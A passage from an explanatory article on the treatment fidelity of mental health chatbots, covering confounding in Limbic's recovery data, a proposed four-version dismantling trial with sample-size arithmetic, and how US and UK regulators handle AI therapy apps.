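Such differences could produce the whole gap. Suppose that 60% of committed users recover and 25% of occasional users do, and that the layer has no effect on either. If committed users make up 77% of the high-exposure group and 23% of the other, the recovery rates will be:

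High exposure: 0.77 × 60% + 0.23 × 25% = 52%

Lower exposure: 0.23 × 60% + 0.77 × 25% = 33%

These proportions are invented, and the layer may well have helped. Limbic also reports that sessions with more exposure to the layer had higher clinical quality, as one would expect if the layer helped. But the structured exercises might have helped just as much without it, and the NHS patients' recovery may be due more to their therapists than to the app.

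The randomized part of the study does not show whether more skillful delivery improves recovery, because it compared only the skill of chatbots and therapists in a live session. The recovery figures come from people who were not randomized. Limbic could test the link by randomly assigning some users to a version of the app with the layer turned down, while keeping the exercises and safety checks the same.

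### A trial that varies only fidelity

Researchers would need to randomize fidelity to find out whether it helps patients. This is difficult with human therapists, who can't easily deliver a treatment well to one patient and leave parts out for the next without also changing their manner. A chatbot can leave parts out and keep its manner the same. It would therefore allow an unusually well-controlled dismantling trial, a design researchers often use to see whether patients do worse when part of a treatment is removed.

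A trial of behavioural activation could use four versions of the same chatbot:

| | Replies sent as written | Replies checked for skill |
|---|---|---|
| **Model follows the prompt alone** | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| **Program code prevents skipped steps** | Version 3 | Version 4 |

Comparing the rows would show whether better adherence helps the patient, and comparing the columns would show whether better competence does. In the swimming example, version 3 would always ask what might keep the young woman from the pool. Version 2 might not ask, but if she said the pool had closed, the check should stop the chatbot from congratulating her on thinking ahead.

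All four versions should use the same model, tone, session length and emergency procedure. Before recruiting patients, the team should check with simulated patients that the versions differ in fidelity and little else. Version 1 would be an ordinary prompted chatbot, so nobody would get a treatment that was deliberately made worse.

During the trial, clinicians who don't know which version of the chatbot ran each session would score a random sample of sessions. The team would also record whether patients understood the plan and carried it out. If version 3 delivers more of the treatment but no more patients carry out the plan, then either they don't understand it or they understand it but don't act on it. Symptoms should be the main outcome. The analysis should include everyone who was randomized, because a stricter chatbot may lead some people to drop out, and counting only those who finished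 would leave them out.

All four versions would be active treatments, so the differences in outcome would probably be small. The usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations is:

People needed per side of the comparison ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

For a difference of 0.2, the trial needs about 392 people on each side, or 784 in all, and the same 784 can be used for both comparisons. If 30% don't complete the final questionnaire, the trial would need to recruit about 1,120. That is large for a psychotherapy trial, but only about an eighth of the number of users in Limbic's analysis.

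The intrusive-memory treatment needs a different comparison. Everyone would play the game after the memory reminder. A trained person would teach one group by text chat, the AI guide would teach another, and a third would get only written instructions. A fourth group could play for points, without any mention of mental rotation. If the fourth group did as well as the others, the instruction to use mental rotation, which the guide focused on most, would not matter much.

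### What regulators ask for

Regulators mostly ask whether a product is safe and effective, and the rules described here do not require developers to have sessions scored against a treatment manual.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to requiring fidelity. In 2017, it created a category for computerized behavioural therapy devices when it authorized reSET, an app for substance use disorder. The rules for this category require clinical data that describe a validated model of behavioural therapy and validate that model "as implemented by the device". They do not specify a scale, minimum coverage or acceptable drift rate. Such validation is also harder for a generative chatbot because its content changes from session to session. An FDA advisory committee discussed generative mental health devices in November 2025, but it can only advise the agency, not set requirements.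 Developers who market a chatbot for general wellness, without claiming to treat a disorder, may avoid this review.

In February 2025, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency issued guidance on when digital mental health software counts as a medical device. This depends on the software's intended purpose and what it does. If it counts as a medical device, the manufacturer must show that it is safe and performs as intended. Fidelity ratings could help show this, but the guidance does not separately require them.

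US states regulate AI therapy very differently. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that prohibits companies from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients. Even a chatbot with perfect fidelity scores would therefore be illegal there as a stand-alone therapist. Utah allows mental health chatbots and, under a law from the same year, offers companies a legal defence if they meet certain conditions, such as involving licensed therapists in development and testing the chatbot's safety. A company could use fidelity ratings to show that its chatbot follows good clinical practice, but the law does not specifically require them.
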